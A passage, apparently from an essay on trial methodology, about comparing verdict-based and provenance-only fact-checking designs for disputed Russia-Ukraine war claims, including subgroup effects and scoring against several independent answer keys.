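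An average could hide differences between the two sides of a conflict. Russian participants might reject a correct verdict about the monastery but change their minds after seeing the drone wreckage, while Ukrainian participants might do equally well with either design. Provenance would then be the better design for that dispute, even if verdicts did better across all claims. Verdicts could also be better for a particular dispute even if provenance did better overall.

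A finding of "no significant difference" would mean little in a small trial, but a large trial would let researchers say how big a difference they had ruled out. If they could rule out any difference above 3 points, a developer could reasonably choose between the designs on cost, speed or resistance to manipulation.

### Who could write the answer key?

The Russian and Ukrainian governments won't agree on who started the war, so no answer key that covers that question will satisfy both. A panel with members from each side might agree on narrower questions if it chose the method before seeing the evidence. For example, it could agree that matching a video to satellite images will settle where it was filmed. Giving each side a veto over claims would be a mistake, because the side with more to hide could remove the claims that embarrassed it.

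Such a panel would agree more easily on where a claim came from than on whether it was true. Russians and Ukrainians can both accept that the Defence Ministry blamed a Patriot missile on 15 June 2026, even if they disagree about what hit the roof. If the trial kept only the questions on which everyone agreed, it would contain many questions about who said what and few about what happened. This selection would favour the provenance-only design.

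A better method is to have several panels write separate answer keys and publish the evidence for each answer. One panel could come from each side of the dispute, and others from countries with less at stake. The researchers would then score the trial with every key. They only need to find out whether the panels' disagreements change which design does better, so the panels don't have to agree on every claim.

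Disagreements over the answer key often won't change which design scores higher. Suppose the provenance design leads the verdict design by 8 points under one key, and a second key reverses the answers to 10% of the claims. If provenance led by 20 points on those disputed claims under the first key, it would trail by 20 points on them under the second. Its overall lead would fall by 0.10 × 40 = 4 points, leaving it 4 points ahead.
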